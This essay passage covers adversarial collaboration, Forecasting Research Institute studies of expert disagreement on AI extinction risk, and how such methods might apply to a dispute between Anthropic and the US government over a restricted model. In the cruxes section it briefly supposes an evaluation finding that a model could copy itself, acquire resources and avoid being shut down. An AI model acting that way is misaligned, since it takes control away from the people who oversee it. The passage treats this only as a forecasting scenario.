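Needing everyone to accept a test can also weaken it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, explains that researchers may have to settle for testing a peripheral prediction, because that is where all the theories predict something. The same could happen in an access dispute if a company and a government agreed to test only code with simple, known faults.

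### Two months of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction, a question no experiment can settle soon. It began with a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, although they had four months to discuss their forecasts and incentives to share their best arguments.

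Some readers thought the participants had not engaged seriously enough, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The researchers chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters. The researchers also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

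Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics did extra reading on the case for concern and questioned outside experts.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
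| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The median estimates moved about five percentage points closer, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public reacted to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The project had no comparison group that skipped the discussions, so it cannot show how much the arguments contributed. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, since each camp could summarise the other's best arguments well.

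#### What would have moved them

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They weighed how much an event would change someone's mind by how likely that person thought it was. The calculation starts from a rule of probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Here U is the catastrophe and C is the crux. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 per cent after such a finding and 0.10 per cent without one. But the median sceptic also gave the finding only a 1 per cent chance. Putting these medians into the formula gives

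0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.10% ≈ 0.11%

Some evidence would have made sceptics ten times more worried, but they thought they were unlikely to see it. This is to be expected, because someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent. Learning the answer to the METR question would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

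The two camps mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared about research into keeping AI systems under control, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Both would have learned a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, and Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because trusted colleagues would not do so without surprising new information. Whether the government would require tests before a model's release made no difference to the median estimate in either camp.

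The camps were closer on other questions. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. One sceptic thought a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, so people can agree on what to do even when their estimates are far apart.

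Later results have not shown which camp to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. This is weak evidence about how well either group can predict the year 2100, because a forecaster can be good at short-term questions and bad at long-term ones.

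### How experts influence governments

Adversarial collaborations test whether experts persuade each other, but officials still have to decide what to do. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas gave an influential account of how experts affect such decisions. He described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and some idea of what policy should achieve. Haas argued that officials turn to these experts when they face a problem they do not understand, and that the experts can change a government's aims as well as how it pursues them.

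Haas's best-known example is the Mediterranean Action Plan of 1975, an agreement to reduce pollution that brought together rivals such as Greece and Turkey. The United Nations Environment Programme supported research and monitoring by scientists around the Mediterranean. Algeria's leaders at first saw pollution control as a threat to industrial growth. He argued that they became more supportive as ecologists gained influence inside the government.

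The main criticism is that governments choose which experts to hear. An official can appoint people who already favour the desired policy and then present their advice as the reason for it. In that case the experts' influence partly reflects what the government wanted. American and Soviet weapons specialists, for example, measured nuclear explosions together in 1988 only because their governments had decided to let them.

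Model testers have some features of an epistemic community. They use similar methods and move between companies and public institutes. But they do not necessarily share a view of what governments should do, and UK AISI has declined to tell ministers which models are safe. The criticism also seems to apply to them, given the White House's objection to Collin Burns as director of CAISI.

### What carries over to an access dispute

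None of these studies involved a developer and a government examining a model together, so applying the findings to them takes some guesswork. A jailbreak is much more like the Linda problem than like the risk of extinction by 2100, because researchers can repeat it within hours and neither side has to wait decades to learn who was right. Kahneman and Hertwig's experience suggests that the two sides may still disagree about what the result means.

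Their rule that each side chooses one further test would be useful in a dispute over model access. In June 2026, Anthropic and the government could first have written down which results would justify keeping the model offline. Anthropic could then have chosen the comparison with weaker models, and the government could have chosen the test on harder code. Agreeing on a severity scale before the next dispute would partly settle which results justify keeping a model offline.

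Finding an arbiter would be harder in a dispute over model access. CAISI had the skills, but it belonged to the department that had restricted the model. As arbiter, Mellers had all the data and the right to publish, while government testers may hold classified results that they can't show the company.

When money and power are at stake, it is hard to tell whether someone who agrees has been persuaded or has given in. Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig could close the other's laboratory, and each would mainly have lost some pride by admitting a mistake. A company whose best product is offline has good reason to accept a repair it considers unnecessary. Its agreement is evidence that it preferred the terms to a longer shutdown, but not necessarily that its engineers changed their minds about the flaw.

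The scholars Isch and colleagues questioned often advised choosing one's adversary carefully. A company and a government in a dispute can't choose each other, but they can choose who represents them. Anthropic's talks with Howard Lutnick appear to have gone better after Tom Brown took over from Dario Amodei as its representative.
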